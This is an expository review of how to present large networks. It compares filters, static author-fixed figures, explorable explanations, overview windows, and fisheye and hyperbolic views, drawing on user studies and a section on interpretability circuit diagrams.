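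Helveg opens with only the projects visible, and users can expand them one by one. They can also search, then highlight the matches or remove everything else. Five professional developers tried it for 33 to 45 minutes on an unfamiliar archive of videos and other media, with at most 3,760 nodes. They correctly worked out what several projects were for, and found a class so large that they thought it should be split up.

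That last finding counts against relying on filters. The developers noticed the class because its node was big, and a name search would have helped only someone who already suspected that class. They also disliked the most powerful filter, which required writing JavaScript, a different programming language. Štěpánek and colleagues concluded that Helveg couldn't handle large projects without its filters and scaled poorly beyond projects of about this size.

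*Helveg* (Štěpánek, Kuťák and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the tool, which the same five developers tested. Users could now build a filter by choosing a property, an operator and a value from menus. All five strongly agreed that this was better than the earlier search methods, and their ratings of the tool's interactivity and intuitiveness rose. Readability improved less clearly. One developer lowered the readability score because the layout was slow, and another complained about nodes "moving beneath my hands". The new version also had a tree view of the code, which users had requested.

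These results suggest that easy filters make a diagram of a few thousand nodes more pleasant to use, but they don't show that filters are enough. The developers could also expand and collapse nodes, so the studies can't isolate the effect of filtering. Neither study compared Helveg with ordinary documentation, and in the second, users who knew the old version rated its replacement, which probably favored the new one.

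### Finding what nobody asked for

The main objection to starting from a question is that people see only what they thought to ask for. Štěpánek and colleagues point out that newcomers to a software project can't search it effectively because they don't know it yet. Van Ham and Perer also recognize that users need a way to find the first node. They suggest using a text search or choosing the node from a simplified picture of all the items, such as a scatterplot, which is a sensible solution but also a kind of overview.

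Their main reply is that the program can point to things the user didn't ask for. *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* is a fair example, since the analyst's search terms would never have found it. But these hints work best near the starting point, because the score falls with distance. An important cluster on the far side of the network will rarely produce a hint. Hints also can't show that something is missing from the collection, which a good overview might.

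The hints also depend on which properties raise a node's score. Van Ham and Perer found that heavily cited procedural cases kept appearing in their views even when they were of little legal interest, so they stopped counting citations beyond 1,600 toward a case's importance. Von Landesberger and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Entity Graph Guidance*, designed a system that uses journalists' own preferences, among other inputs, to direct them to relevant parts of a network. This probably makes the suggestions more relevant, but it also makes them less likely to surprise anyone. A score could instead favor nodes with unusual connections, though many of these would be errors or trivia.

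In *Challenges in Visual Data Analysis*, Keim, Mansmann and colleagues argue that many datasets are too large and complex to draw directly, so automatic analysis should come before the first picture as well as after it. They rewrote Shneiderman's rule as "Analyse First - Show the Important - Zoom, Filter and Analyse Further - Details on Demand". In their network security example, a program first searches the recorded traffic for changes and signs of intrusion. The analyst then picks out a small set of suspicious incidents from the results and examines those more carefully.

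This answers part of the objection, because the program examines the whole dataset, not just the part around the user's question. In the banking example, it could add up the money that moves between each pair of accounts in two steps. The $200,000 from A to B would then stand out, even if the analyst had never heard of A. But someone would first have to think of adding up two-step payments. If the program looked only for large single payments, it would miss A just as the threshold did.

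Keim and colleagues also say that if a computer can solve a well-defined problem on its own, people should let it and skip the interactive display. That leaves visual exploration for problems in which nobody can say exactly what to look for, which are also those in which an automatic first step is most likely to leave out something important. Keim and colleagues support their rule with examples but don't test how often such omissions happen.

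## The case for a figure fixed by its author

Someone has usually finished exploring a network by the time it appears in a published argument. The fraud analyst who traced $200,000 from account A to account B doesn't need readers to repeat the search. A static figure can show A, B, C and a single box labeled "40 accounts, $5,000 each", with the total amount on each of three arrows. Because the author has merged the small payments by hand, readers are unlikely to mistake C for B's main source of money, as they might if a filter hid those payments.

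A fixed figure can save a lot of time. Suppose the analyst needed 40 hours to find the pattern and the report has 1,000 readers. If each reader understands the figure in two minutes, together they spend about 33 hours on it. If each had to find the pattern in an interactive display, and needed only half an hour, they would spend 500 hours, and some would probably miss it.

A static figure also gives everyone the same evidence. A reviewer can object to one arrow, the author can reply, and a third person can judge who is right. Two people who explore a network separately may never see the same view, so they have to work out what each of them saw before they can settle a disagreement.

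Static figures are also easier to cite and keep. Picture files from the 2000s still open, but many interactive news graphics from those years no longer run in ordinary browsers because they relied on Flash, a plug-in that Adobe stopped supporting at the end of 2020.

Finally, a reader working out what a slider does isn't thinking about the payments. With a fixed figure, the author can direct attention to the claim. *Crossing the Chasm* (Snyder, Stone and Heer, 2026) connects the techniques designers use, such as annotation and color, with what they want readers to do, such as notice a fact or interpret it. In one example, a line chart of the issues American voters associate with the Democratic Party, the labels run from left to right, so readers see the working class first and the newer issues afterwards. An author can guide readers through a network in the same way by numbering the steps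 of one path and drawing everything else in gray.

Snyder and colleagues argue that such a graphic should often be judged by whether readers learned what the author meant them to learn, rather than by speed and accuracy. They expect annotations and similar techniques to help, but leave testing this to future work.

### What the author leaves out

An author who directs readers' attention can also mislead them, even unintentionally. Snyder and colleagues describe a chart of weekly deaths in the London cholera outbreak of 1854. A label marks the removal of the handle from the Broad Street pump, which the physician John Snow suspected of spreading the disease. Deaths fall after the label, so the removal appears to have worked. But daily deaths were already falling before the removal, and readers can't recover the daily counts from the weekly chart.

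The author of a network figure has even more to choose, including the grouping, the threshold, the layout and the part of the network to draw. Suppose an author looks through 20 subfields of the citation network for a striking pattern, and each subfield has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. If the subfields are independent, the chance of finding at least one such pattern is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

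A figure of one subfield looks the same whether the author examined only that subfield or 20. The author could state the number in the text, but people who browse a network rarely count the places they looked. Readers therefore all see the same evidence but cannot tell how the author selected it.

### Explorable explanations

In *Explorable Explanations* (2011), the interface designer Bret Victor made the best-known argument against leaving readers with a fixed page. He describes an active reader as someone who asks questions, considers alternatives and doubts the author. On an ordinary page, such readers can think of questions but can't answer them, so, he writes, "we blindly trust, or blindly don't".

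One of his examples is a California ballot proposal to add $18 to each car's annual registration bill in return for free admission to state parks. In his version of the analysis, readers can drag the fee to another amount, such as $10, and can also change the share of people who pay it and the price of admission. The text then updates the parks' budget, the number of visits and whether parks would have to close.

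Another example is a textbook description of an audio filter, with six linked displays of its behavior. By changing the settings, readers can discover that the filter becomes unstable in some cases and that a formula in the text is only an approximation. A conventional textbook might have printed two examples that showed neither problem.

Victor complained that most interactive widgets put people in a sandbox and leave them to work things out for themselves. He wanted the author to guide the reader, and he wanted the text to make sense to someone who never touched a control. He therefore agreed with much of the case for a fixed figure, but he thought readers should be able to change the assumptions behind the author's claim.

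In the banking example, suppose the report claims that C is B's main source of money, and readers can change the cutoff below which the program hides payments. A reader who lowers it to $5,000 would see the share of B's money that comes from C fall from 100% to 20%, and learn that the claim depends on the cutoff.

But an author who knows this can print both versions side by side as small multiples and reach readers who would never have moved the slider. The explorable version has the clearest advantage when the author hasn't noticed the problem or would rather not mention it. Even then, the author decides what readers can adjust. If they can change the cutoff but not the time period or the list of accounts, they may be unable to test the weakest assumption. Victor's earlier prototype, *Ten Brighter Ideas*, went further by letting readers edit the source code of its model and visit the original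 source of every number.

In a 2024 postscript, Victor wrote that people had come to use "explorable explanation" for any article with interactive pictures. Almost all of these articles were made for teaching, while he had meant an argument whose facts, assumptions and calculations readers could see and edit. A network drawing that readers can only pan and zoom would meet the looser definition. To meet Victor's, it would also have to let readers regroup the nodes, change the rule that removed edges and check whether the author's conclusion still held.

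Other advocates of interactive articles argue that they encourage active reading. An article can ask readers to draw their guess before it reveals the data, hide technical details until someone wants them, and let people run a simulation without installing anything. These advocates concede that such articles take much longer to make, that they can be hard for people with disabilities to use, and that few experiments have tested whether readers learn more from them. Readers can also be active on paper, where they can trace a path through a printed network with a finger, circle a group of nodes and write a question in the margin.

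### Whether readers use the controls

All of this assumes that readers will use the controls, and by 2016 some experienced newspaper designers doubted it. The Mario Blog's *Interactive graphics* (2016) quotes Archie Tse, then deputy graphics editor of *The New York Times*, on why the paper was making fewer interactive graphics. Readers weren't getting to the content behind tabs, sliders and step-by-step buttons. "Readers just want to scroll," he said. He advised designers to assume that nobody would ever see a tooltip, a note that appears when the pointer is over part of a graphic. Making interactive graphics work on every kind of device was also expensive. Martin Stabe, the editor responsible for interactive graphics at the *Financial Times*, gave that expense as his reason for trying every other option first.

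These editors had watched large audiences use their work, so their view deserves weight, but it was about news readers. Someone glancing at an election chart has less reason to click than a researcher who needs to know whether a circuit diagram is correct.

Gregor Aisch explains in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* that he found 85% of readers didn't click a prominent button in a couple of *Times* graphics from 2015. Those readers still saw the graphics, but articles reported that 85% of visitors to the *Times* website ignored interactive graphics altogether. Storybench's *What history can tell us about the future of interactive journalism* presents Aisch and Tse as representatives of two different strands of thought, but they agreed that designers shouldn't hide anything crucial behind a click. Aisch argued that the 15% who did click are still worth serving.

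Aisch's best example is a graphic about right-wing and far-right parties in 20 European countries. The static version already showed the main results, and tooltips added party names and vote percentages. Readers from many countries checked these details and found mistakes that led to a record number of corrections. Aisch believes no one would have found the errors without the tooltips. A printed table with the same names and percentages would probably have exposed them too, so the example supports publishing the details at least as much as it supports interaction.

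The example also suggests that the share of readers who click is a poor measure of how useful a control is. If 100,000 people see a graphic and one in a thousand checks a number, 100 people are looking for errors. One good correction improves the graphic for everyone who sees it later. But a control that only 15% of readers use is nearly useless for explaining the main claim.

*Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web* (Conlen, Kale and Heer, 2019) contains the most detailed public evidence on what readers do with interactive articles. The researchers recorded how readers scrolled through and used three articles, which together received more than 50,000 visits. *Beat Basics* explained two musical rhythms, another introduced methods for reducing data with many variables to two dimensions, and the third taught people to tune a guitar. The table gives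 the results for readers on desktop and laptop computers.

| Article | Median time on page | Reached the final section | Use of a central feature | Use of an optional feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm | 54% used an audio link in the text |
| Dimensionality reduction | 116 seconds | 76% | Median of four looks at individual artworks | About 45% opened details of the algorithms |
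| Guitar tuning | 78 seconds | 45% | Median of 42 tuning adjustments | 2% changed the example of beat frequencies |

Readers were willing to use controls that were central to an article but often skipped the rest. In the article on dimensionality reduction, 41% of readers who reached the end never opened the descriptions of the other algorithms, because these were behind buttons. The same article had a slider that rearranged a collection of artworks. The typical reader never moved it, and only about 5% alternated between moving it and looking at individual artworks. Conlen and colleagues concluded that the slider was less effective than its designers had intended.

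A much larger share of readers played a rhythm in *Beat Basics* (85%) than clicked a button in the *Times* (15%). Part of the difference may be that readers of *Beat Basics* could start the sound by moving the pointer over a graphic. Some may have done so by accident, though the median of 16 interactions suggests that most kept going on purpose. The audiences also differed, as many readers found *Beat Basics* through a forum for music teachers or a site popular with programmers and so had probably chosen the subject. On phones, where the articles worked less well, the median visit to *Beat Basics* lasted only 20 seconds.

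The logs are good evidence against the claim that readers won't use the controls. They can't show whether the controls helped readers understand, because they record only actions and no group received a static version for comparison. Experiments on animation and learning address that question more directly.

### Stories that open into exploration

Many designers combine fixed presentation with interactive exploration. In *Narrative Visualization*, Segel and Heer (2010) reviewed graphics from journalism and research and placed them on a scale from author-driven to reader-driven. An author-driven graphic has a fixed order, a strong message and little interaction. In a reader-driven graphic, people can view the material in any order and interact freely, and the author says little. Teaching slides from the University of Washington associate the author-driven approach with storytelling, speed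 and clarity, and the reader-driven approach with asking questions, finding things and exploring.

Segel and Heer describe three common forms between these ends. In one, the martini glass, readers first follow the author's story in a fixed order (the narrow stem) and then explore freely (the wide bowl). The fraud report could begin with the simple drawing of A, B, C and the 40 accounts. After the explanation, the full network of payments would open with the same accounts highlighted, and readers could look for other patterns.

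An interactive slideshow allows some exploration at every step. One slide might show the large payments and the next add the small ones, and readers could click any visible account before moving on. In a drill-down story, the author introduces a general theme and readers choose which case to open. A drill-down version of the citation network might start with the ten fields and give the author's explanation of whichever field a reader selects.

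Aisch describes a graphic from early 2016 with a structure much like the martini glass. It simulated the Republican presidential primaries under each state's delegate rules. Readers first saw several scenarios that the designers had prepared, including one in which Donald Trump won and another in which Marco Rubio did. At the end, readers could use sliders to create their own scenarios. Aisch thought this openness helped readers trust the analysis, but he doesn't report measuring their trust.

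*Storytelling in Information Visualizations* (Boy and colleagues, 2015) reports three field experiments in which an introductory story did not seem to increase exploration of a graphic, although the researchers had expected it to. The experiments ran on a news and opinion site and a gallery of visualizations. Some visitors saw a story before an exploratory graphic, and others went straight to the graphic. The researchers judged exploration from clicks, pointer movements over the graphic and time on the page.

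The stories may still have worked. Readers may have explored no more because the introduction had already told them what they wanted to know. The result is a bigger problem for an author who tells a one-sided story and relies on the exploration at the end to correct it. Many readers may stop at the story, so it should be fair on its own.

Better tools can make it easier to publish both forms. *Living Papers* describes a toolkit that turns one source document into a static PDF and an interactive web page, converting the interactive parts into static content for the PDF. This also helps with archiving, since the PDF should remain readable if the web page stops working. However, the author still has to choose which states of a figure to print, and so decides what most readers will see. A figure with three controls and ten settings for each has 1,000 possible states, of which the PDF might show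 two.

### From Distill to circuit diagrams

Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, have been unusually willing to publish interactive figures. Many published them in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal founded in 2017 that treated interactive graphics as part of a scientific article. In the postscript, Victor recommends the journal to people looking for good explorable articles. In 2020, *Distill* began publishing a series on circuits, in which Chris Olah and colleagues tried to explain image-recognition models by studying individual neurons and the connections between them.

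In July 2021, the editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They were volunteers who cited burnout, and they thought that most people who write such articles could now publish the work themselves. The decision suggests that the newspaper editors were right about the effort involved, though it is little evidence of whether readers benefited.

Olah, who had co-founded *Distill*, was by then at the AI company Anthropic. Later in 2021, he and his colleagues there started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for their research on language models. Its articles on attribution graphs, including *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen and colleagues, present a simplified diagram alongside the full interactive graph. Readers can follow the argument from the diagram alone, but if they doubt one of its supernodes, they can open the graph and inspect the features inside. They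 can do this while still reading the argument, unlike readers of a martini-glass story.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also publish both kinds of figure in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, and describe how they got from one to the other. Their method, ACC++, traces why a model's attention heads, which move information between words, attend to the words they do. The nodes of the resulting graph are parts of the model, and the edges are signals between them. A language model writes a short description of each signal.

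One task is to complete sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the right answer is Kelly. For the model Gemma-2 2B, an earlier version of the method produced graphs averaging 688 nodes and 7,086 edges on this task. ACC++ reduced that to 87 nodes and 215 edges. For GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller model, the new graphs average 85 nodes and 154 edges. The smaller graphs are far easier to draw, but 215 edges is still about the size at which most people failed in the path-finding experiment by Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues.

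Franco and colleagues therefore provide an interactive viewer. Readers can hide weak edges, remove nodes that don't connect to the output, and click on an edge to see its strength, its description and 40 passages in which the signal was especially strong. To make the static figures, the researchers studied these interactive graphs and picked out the most prominent signals and components. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped by summarizing the main paths from the graph and the descriptions of its edges.

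One of the finished figures puts two GPT-2 circuits side by side. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, the right answer is the second name. Four attention heads mark Kelly as the "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head uses that mark to select her name. The other sentence is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Here the right answer, Justin, is the first name, so the same later head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Readers can see this difference quickly in the figure, but they would probably struggle to find it by comparing two graphs with about 150 edges each.

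The selection is the weak point, since Franco and colleagues don't define "salient" with a numerical cutoff and another team could keep different paths from the same graph. Claude also worked from descriptions written by another language model, so a wrong description could affect which edges appear in the figure as well as how readers interpret them. In a large automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small and 31% of those in Gemma-2 2B counted as interpretable, meaning that their descriptions distinguished relevant passages from random ones reliably enough. The researchers used a stronger model to write the descriptions for the figures they studied by hand, but they still call their interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

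The interactive versions are meant to let readers audit the figures. A reader should be able to catch some errors in a few clicks, such as an arrow that isn't in the graph. Checking what a figure omits is much harder. If it keeps 20 of 154 edges, a reader has to judge the other 134, including whether many weak ones matter in combination, as the 80 small payments did. That means repeating much of the search that the figure was supposed to save.

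Authors could reduce this work by printing beside each node the share of its total input carried by the edges left in the drawing. In the banking example, a drawing that showed only C's payment would have "20%" next to B, and readers would know to ask where the other 80% came from.

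## Whether a separate overview helps people find their way

Readers have to find the right part of the full network, whether they are checking a published figure against it or exploring it freely. Designers often add a separate overview to help, but it did not reliably save time in the comparisons that Hornbæk and Hertzum reviewed.

One reason for the mixed results is that an overview window also creates extra work for users. Cockburn and colleagues point out that when an interface spreads information over different places or times, users have to work out how the pieces fit together and where they are in the whole. With an overview window, they look back and forth between two pictures at different scales.

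### Two maps, with and without an overview

Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant (2002), in *Navigation Patterns and Usability of Zoomable User Interfaces*, tested whether people who can already zoom also benefit from an overview. Their 32 participants, mostly students, answered ten questions about a map of Washington State and ten about a map of Montana, using an overview for one map but not the other. The overview was a small picture of the whole state, with a box around the current view that people could drag or resize. Half of the questions named the places involved, such as which of two cities was farther north. The other half required a wider search, such as finding the two biggest lakes.

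Participants were equally accurate with and without the overview, and 26 of the 32 (81%) preferred to have it. Tasks on the Montana map took about 107 seconds either way, but tasks on the Washington map took 22% longer with the overview (84 seconds versus 69). Participants also remembered the locations of more cities and counties on the Washington map after working without the overview, but not on the Montana map.

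Hornbæk and colleagues think the labels explain the difference between the maps. The Washington map used semantic zoom, showing the names of 39 counties at first and adding 261 cities at a magnification of five and 533 landmarks at ten. All 806 labels on the Montana map were the same size and reached normal reading size only at a magnification of seven. On the Washington map, the labels in the main window already showed people where they were, so they learned little from the overview.

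This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers meant to separate the effect of the labels from that of the state, but this would have taken four maps and they made only two. The maps had similar numbers of objects at similar densities, but the questions about one map may still have been harder.

The researchers also think that switching between the two windows takes effort. Tasks in which people moved or resized the box took 20% longer than tasks in which they left it alone, and times were longer when people switched more often. This doesn't establish that switching caused the delay, because people may have turned to the overview when they were already stuck. The box was also hard to use. At the highest magnification of 20, it measured only 13 by 10 pixels.

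Earlier experiments had found that overviews save time. In one, by North and Shneiderman, people browsed population data 30% to 80% faster with an overview. But the people without one had to use scrollbars, which are a slow way to cross a large space. Good zooming may remove much of the need for an overview.

If switching is the problem, users should do better when the surroundings are visible without a separate window. In *Focus Plus Context Screens*, Baudisch and Good describe a display with a sharp central area inside a larger, less sharp one, so that users see the surroundings in their peripheral vision. They report that in a 2002 experiment, users worked faster and made fewer errors with this display than with overviews or zooming. This fits the idea that splitting attention between windows hurts performance, although Baudisch and Good were testing their own invention.

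### When an overview saves time

An overview can save a lot of time when people have to inspect many places in turn. Pietriga, Appert and Beaudouin-Lafon (2007), in *Pointing and Beyond*, gave 12 people a search task that required almost no thought. Nine squares formed a grid, and one had rounded corners that became visible only when people magnified it and pressed a key. The program set how many squares a person had to inspect to find the target, whatever order they chose, so nobody could finish early by luck.

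People took 14.8 seconds on average with zooming and an overview, and 21.2 seconds with zooming alone. If k is the number of squares inspected, including the target, the average times in seconds were roughly

zooming alone: 5.1 + 3.2k

zooming with an overview: 7.8 + 1.3k.

People with the overview spent longer arranging the view at the start but less time on each square. By these formulas, zooming alone is slightly faster if the first square is the target (8.3 seconds against 9.1). The overview is faster if the target is the second square or later, and it saves more than 14 seconds if the target is the ninth. Pietriga and colleagues had predicted this because people with only one view must zoom out, move across and zoom in again for every square, while people with an overview can just drag the box.

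(Pietriga and colleagues cite the experiment with the two state maps as a partial success for the overview, but the times in the 2002 paper show the opposite.)

The results of the two experiments are compatible. The squares had no labels, so semantic zoom couldn't help people find the target, and people could see from the start where all the candidates were. Pietriga and colleagues warn against applying their result to every kind of search. They tested one layout, with evenly spaced objects of the same size that all fit in one view.

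Jakobsen and Hornbæk, in *Sizing Up Visualizations*, found a similar difference between tasks within a single experiment. Their 19 participants used city maps on displays of 0.17, 1.5 and 13.8 megapixels. One interface had an overview and a magnified view with a fixed scale, and another had zooming but no overview. Comparing the prices of three houses took 9.1 seconds with the overview and 12.9 seconds with zooming. The overview was no faster for reaching a single target or for following a road and clicking on every overpass. Following a road is the closest of these tasks to tracing a path through a network, so an overview may help less with tracing paths than with making comparisons.

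A larger screen didn't replace the overview. People were much slower on the smallest display but no faster at 13.8 megapixels than at 1.5. They panned and zoomed less on the largest display, but had to move the mouse farther and, with zooming, spent more time looking for the target.

### How much a reader has to remember

Comparing two distant parts of a network is hard because the reader has to carry one part in memory while looking at the other. In *Zooming, Multiple Windows, and Visual Working Memory* (2002), Plumlee and Ware built a mathematical model of this problem, which they refined in *Zooming Versus Multiple Window Interfaces* (2006). They assumed that visual working memory, the short-term store for things a person has just seen, can reliably hold about three simple objects. The total time for a comparison is then roughly

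T = S + V × (B + D),

where S is the time needed to set up the views, V is the number of trips between the two places, B is the time each trip takes, and D is the time spent comparing on arrival.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether two clusters of six papers each have the same pattern of shapes and colors. The reader memorizes three papers in one cluster, goes to the other to check them, memorizes the remaining three there, and goes back to check those. That takes two trips, and clusters of twelve papers each would take four.

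Plumlee and Ware estimated that one trip by zooming takes 5.2 seconds and the comparison takes 0.8 seconds, for a total of 6 seconds. If each cluster has its own window, the reader can make the trip by moving their eyes, which takes about 0.1 seconds, so the total falls to 0.9 seconds. But they estimated that opening and arranging two windows takes about 20 seconds. The table applies these figures to the example.

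| Papers in each cluster | Trips | Time with zooming | Time with two new windows | Time with windows already open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 s | 20.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 6 | 2 | 12 s | 21.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 9 | 3 | 18 s | 22.7 s | 2.7 s |
| 12 | 4 | 24 s | 23.6 s | 3.6 s |

For a single comparison, opening the windows is worthwhile only when the clusters have ten or more papers. If the windows are already open, they are better from the start. Someone who makes several comparisons can also spread the set-up time over all of them. In Plumlee and Ware's task, people compared one sample with up to six candidates, and the model predicted that windows would become faster at about four objects per group.

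The experiment supported this prediction. Twenty people compared groups of one to seven colored shapes to find the candidate that matched the sample. They were faster with zooming when the groups had one or two shapes and faster with windows when they had five or seven. With three or four, there was no significant difference.

People also made many more errors with zooming, which the model hadn't predicted. With seven shapes, someone who can remember three of them must visit the matching group twice to be sure of it, but people visited it only 1.7 times on average before choosing it, so they were apparently guessing. In a second experiment, Plumlee and Ware tracked the eyes of ten people using windows, who looked back and forth even more often than someone who could remember only one shape would need to.

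People seem to check one thing at a time when each check is almost instant. When a check takes several seconds, they try to remember more and stop sooner. A slow interface may therefore lead readers verifying a published network to accept a match they haven't fully checked.

Names can reduce the load on visual memory. A reader can remember "the 1998 paper on auctions" more easily than an unlabeled dot with five lines. In part of the first experiment, people kept silently repeating a list of animals so that they couldn't use words to remember the shapes. This slowed them slightly when they zoomed but not when they used windows. Plumlee and Ware suggest adding views if a comparison involves more than two or three visual features and moving between the places takes more than a second or two.

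Their extra windows showed two details at once, while the main view served as the overview. With an overview and only one magnified view, the reader can jump between the clusters faster but still has to remember one while looking at the other.

### Reading faster and understanding more

Most of these tasks had short, correct answers, so we can learn little from them about whether an overview helps people understand what they see. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2003), in *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents*, came closer to testing this. They had 20 computer science students read scientific articles, either as ordinary scrolling text or with an overview beside the text. In some tasks, the students read a whole article and then wrote an essay about it from memory, and in others they looked up answers to specific questions.

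Students wrote better essays with the overview but took longer to answer questions. Essay grades averaged 2.5 out of 4 with the overview and 2.0 without it, after about 44 minutes of reading in both cases. Each question took 7.1 minutes with the overview and 5.9 without it, and the answers were no better. According to the logs, students reached the relevant passage equally fast either way. With the overview, they were more likely to go on exploring the article afterwards, often by clicking on another part of the overview.

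This extra exploration wastes time for someone who needs one fact. It may be useful to someone who wants to understand the whole, but the reason the essays improved isn't clear from the logs. The essay result also comes from only one experiment, and one researcher graded the essays, though without knowing which interface each student had used.

The students also used a fisheye version, which at first shrank everything except the most important parts, such as headings, the abstract, and the first and last paragraphs of each section. They read about 16% faster with it, but correctly answered an average of only 3.4 of six questions about details they hadn't known to look for, compared with 4.2 after reading ordinary text. They opened 90% of the sections but spent about 30% less time on the parts that had started out shrunk. Nine of them said they disliked relying on an algorithm to choose what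 was readable, but its choices still seem to have influenced what they read closely. A degree-of-interest score might influence readers of a network in the same way, even if they can expand every node it hides.

The way an interface zooms can also affect what people remember. In an experiment by Bederson and Boltman (1999), described by Hornbæk and colleagues, 20 people explored a family tree of nine items in a view that either moved smoothly between magnifications or jumped. People reconstructed the tree from memory better after smooth zooming, but they were neither faster nor more satisfied.

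### Why people prefer an overview that slows them down

In all of these experiments, people liked having an overview, whether or not it saved them time. The table compares each overview with zooming or, for the articles, with ordinary scrolling.

| Task | Time with an overview | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Washington | 22% longer | 26 of 32 preferred the overview |
| Questions about Montana | No significant difference | The same 32 people |
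| Search among nine squares | 30% shorter | 9 of 12 ranked it best of four interfaces |
| Comparison of three houses | 29% shorter | Most of 19 people preferred it |
| Questions about an article | 20% longer | 19 of 20 ranked it best of three interfaces |
| Reading for an essay | No difference | The same 20 people |

Preference is therefore a poor guide to speed. People may not notice the delay, since it is hard to tell 84 seconds from 69 without a clock. They may also reasonably accept an extra 15 seconds if they feel less lost. When Hornbæk and colleagues asked people why they preferred the overview, the most common answer was that it helped them keep track of where they were.

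Users liking an overview can be a good enough reason to include one, especially if they are free to stop using the interface. Hornbæk and colleagues recommend an overview in most cases, but say that designers could leave it out when speed is important, the main view has good labels and zooming is easy. Cockburn and colleagues note that many programs let users hide the overview, which seems a sensible compromise. But evidence that users liked the overview doesn't show that it helped them find or understand anything.

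### From maps and articles to networks

Hornbæk and colleagues argue that results from maps may apply to other kinds of information, because maps also contain groups (cities within counties) and connections (railroads between cities). But they chose maps partly because people find them easier to interpret than abstract displays, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to networks.

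One of their questions required finding the first airport east of a particular county. A question like this wouldn't work for a force-directed drawing of research papers, because directions in it have no fixed meaning. If the program computes the layout again, the genetics papers may end up on the other side of the screen. An overview box in the corner can still show readers which part of the drawing they are looking at, but not what that part is about unless someone has labeled the regions.

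Readers who return to the same drawing can learn where things are even without a separate overview. Researchers call this memory a mental map. It is useful only while the layout stays the same, so an interface that rearranges the nodes after every filter or expansion removes much of the benefit of an overview.

The overview that improved the essays also served as a table of contents, because it showed the articles' section headings at a readable size. A network has no headings until someone groups the nodes and names the groups, so the result is better evidence for a labeled map of ten fields than for a thumbnail of 10,000 unlabeled nodes.

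The results that depend on movement and memory probably carry over better, because they don't require positions to mean anything. Suppose a reader of the citation network selects a paper, and the program highlights the six papers connected to it in both the overview and the main view. If the six are scattered across the drawing, the reader has to inspect them one at a time, much like the squares in the experiment by Pietriga and colleagues. According to their formulas, reaching the sixth would take about 24 seconds with zooming alone and 16 seconds with an overview. The overview would have to highlight the connected papers because it is too small to show individual citations legibly.

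The overview would also have to be large enough to use. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, an overview an eighth of the screen's width and height measures 240 by 135 pixels. At a magnification of 12, where titles become readable in the earlier example, the box inside it would be 20 by 11 pixels, not much bigger than the one people struggled to resize on the state maps. Hornbæk and colleagues recommend an overview of at least a sixteenth of the main view's area, which would double the box's width and height.

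The memory limit should apply to networks as well. Plumlee and Ware mention an analyst comparing two parts of a larger network as a case where their model would apply, and they expect a particular fork in a node-link diagram to take up visual memory much as a simple shape does. They didn't test this, and a cluster with many crossing lines could easily exceed the limit by itself.

Direct tests on networks are rare. Pietriga and colleagues cite one by Nekrasovski and colleagues, in which people moved around a large node-link drawing and compared parts of its structure. Performance with an overview did not differ significantly from performance with panning and zooming.

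## What fisheye and hyperbolic views gain and cost

Because a fisheye view magnifies part of a drawing in place, readers don't have to look back and forth between two windows or remember what was on the screen before they zoomed. Sarkar and Brown (1992), in *Graphical Fisheye Views of Graphs*, pointed out that a separate magnified window also cuts off whatever lies just outside its frame, which in a network includes the far ends of many edges. A fisheye view keeps those ends visible, but it has to distort the drawing to fit them in.

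### How a fisheye stretches a drawing

Furnas used his degree-of-interest score to decide which nodes to show. Sarkar and Brown also changed where the nodes go and how big they are. In their system, the user picks a focus, and the program measures how far each point lies from it horizontally, as a fraction x of the distance from the focus to the edge of the screen. It then moves the point to the fraction

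G(x) = (d + 1)x / (dx + 1),

where d is a distortion factor that the user sets with a slider. The program does the same vertically. If d is 0, nothing moves. If d is 3, a point a quarter of the way to the edge moves to 4 × 0.25 / 1.75 ≈ 0.57, which is more than halfway.

The magnification at each point is the slope of G, which is (d + 1)/(dx + 1)².

| Original distance from focus | Distance in the fisheye (d = 3) | Magnification |
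|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The magnification is d + 1 at the focus and 1/(d + 1) at the edge, so the edge shrinks by the same factor that the center grows. In the imagined network of 10,000 papers, each paper has a square about 14 pixels on a side. With d = 3 and the focus in the middle, a paper at the focus gets about 58 pixels on a side and a paper in a corner gets fewer than four. Titles in the earlier example became readable at a magnification of 12, which requires d = 11 at the focus and leaves papers in the corners about one pixel each.

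Early users found the distorted drawings somewhat unnatural, especially maps. Sarkar and Brown therefore made a second version that applies the formula to the straight-line distance from the focus and keeps the direction unchanged, so that a map looks wrapped around a hemisphere. They didn't claim that a fisheye was the correct way to show a network, and they left its strengths and weaknesses to be measured later.

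### Room for a tree

Lamping, Rao and Pirolli (1995), in *A Focus+Context Technique Based on Hyperbolic Geometry for Visualizing Large Hierarchies*, laid out trees on the hyperbolic plane instead of a flat one. Large trees fit badly on a flat page. If every node has three children, the first level below the root has three nodes and the tenth has 59,049. If each level gets its own ring around the root, with equal gaps between rings, the tenth ring is only ten times as long as the first but has to hold almost 20,000 times as many nodes.

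The hyperbolic plane is a surface on which parallel lines spread apart. A circle of radius r on it has a circumference of 2π sinh r, which is close to πeʳ unless r is small, so the circumference roughly triples with each additional 1.1 units of radius. In a tree with three children per node, the number of nodes also triples at each level, so placing the levels 1.1 units apart keeps the spacing between nodes about the same at every level.

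The program gives each node a wedge of the hyperbolic plane and places the node's children along an arc inside that wedge. Each child then gets its own wedge. Because parallel lines spread apart in the hyperbolic plane, a child's wedge can span about the same angle as its parent's without overlapping its siblings' wedges.

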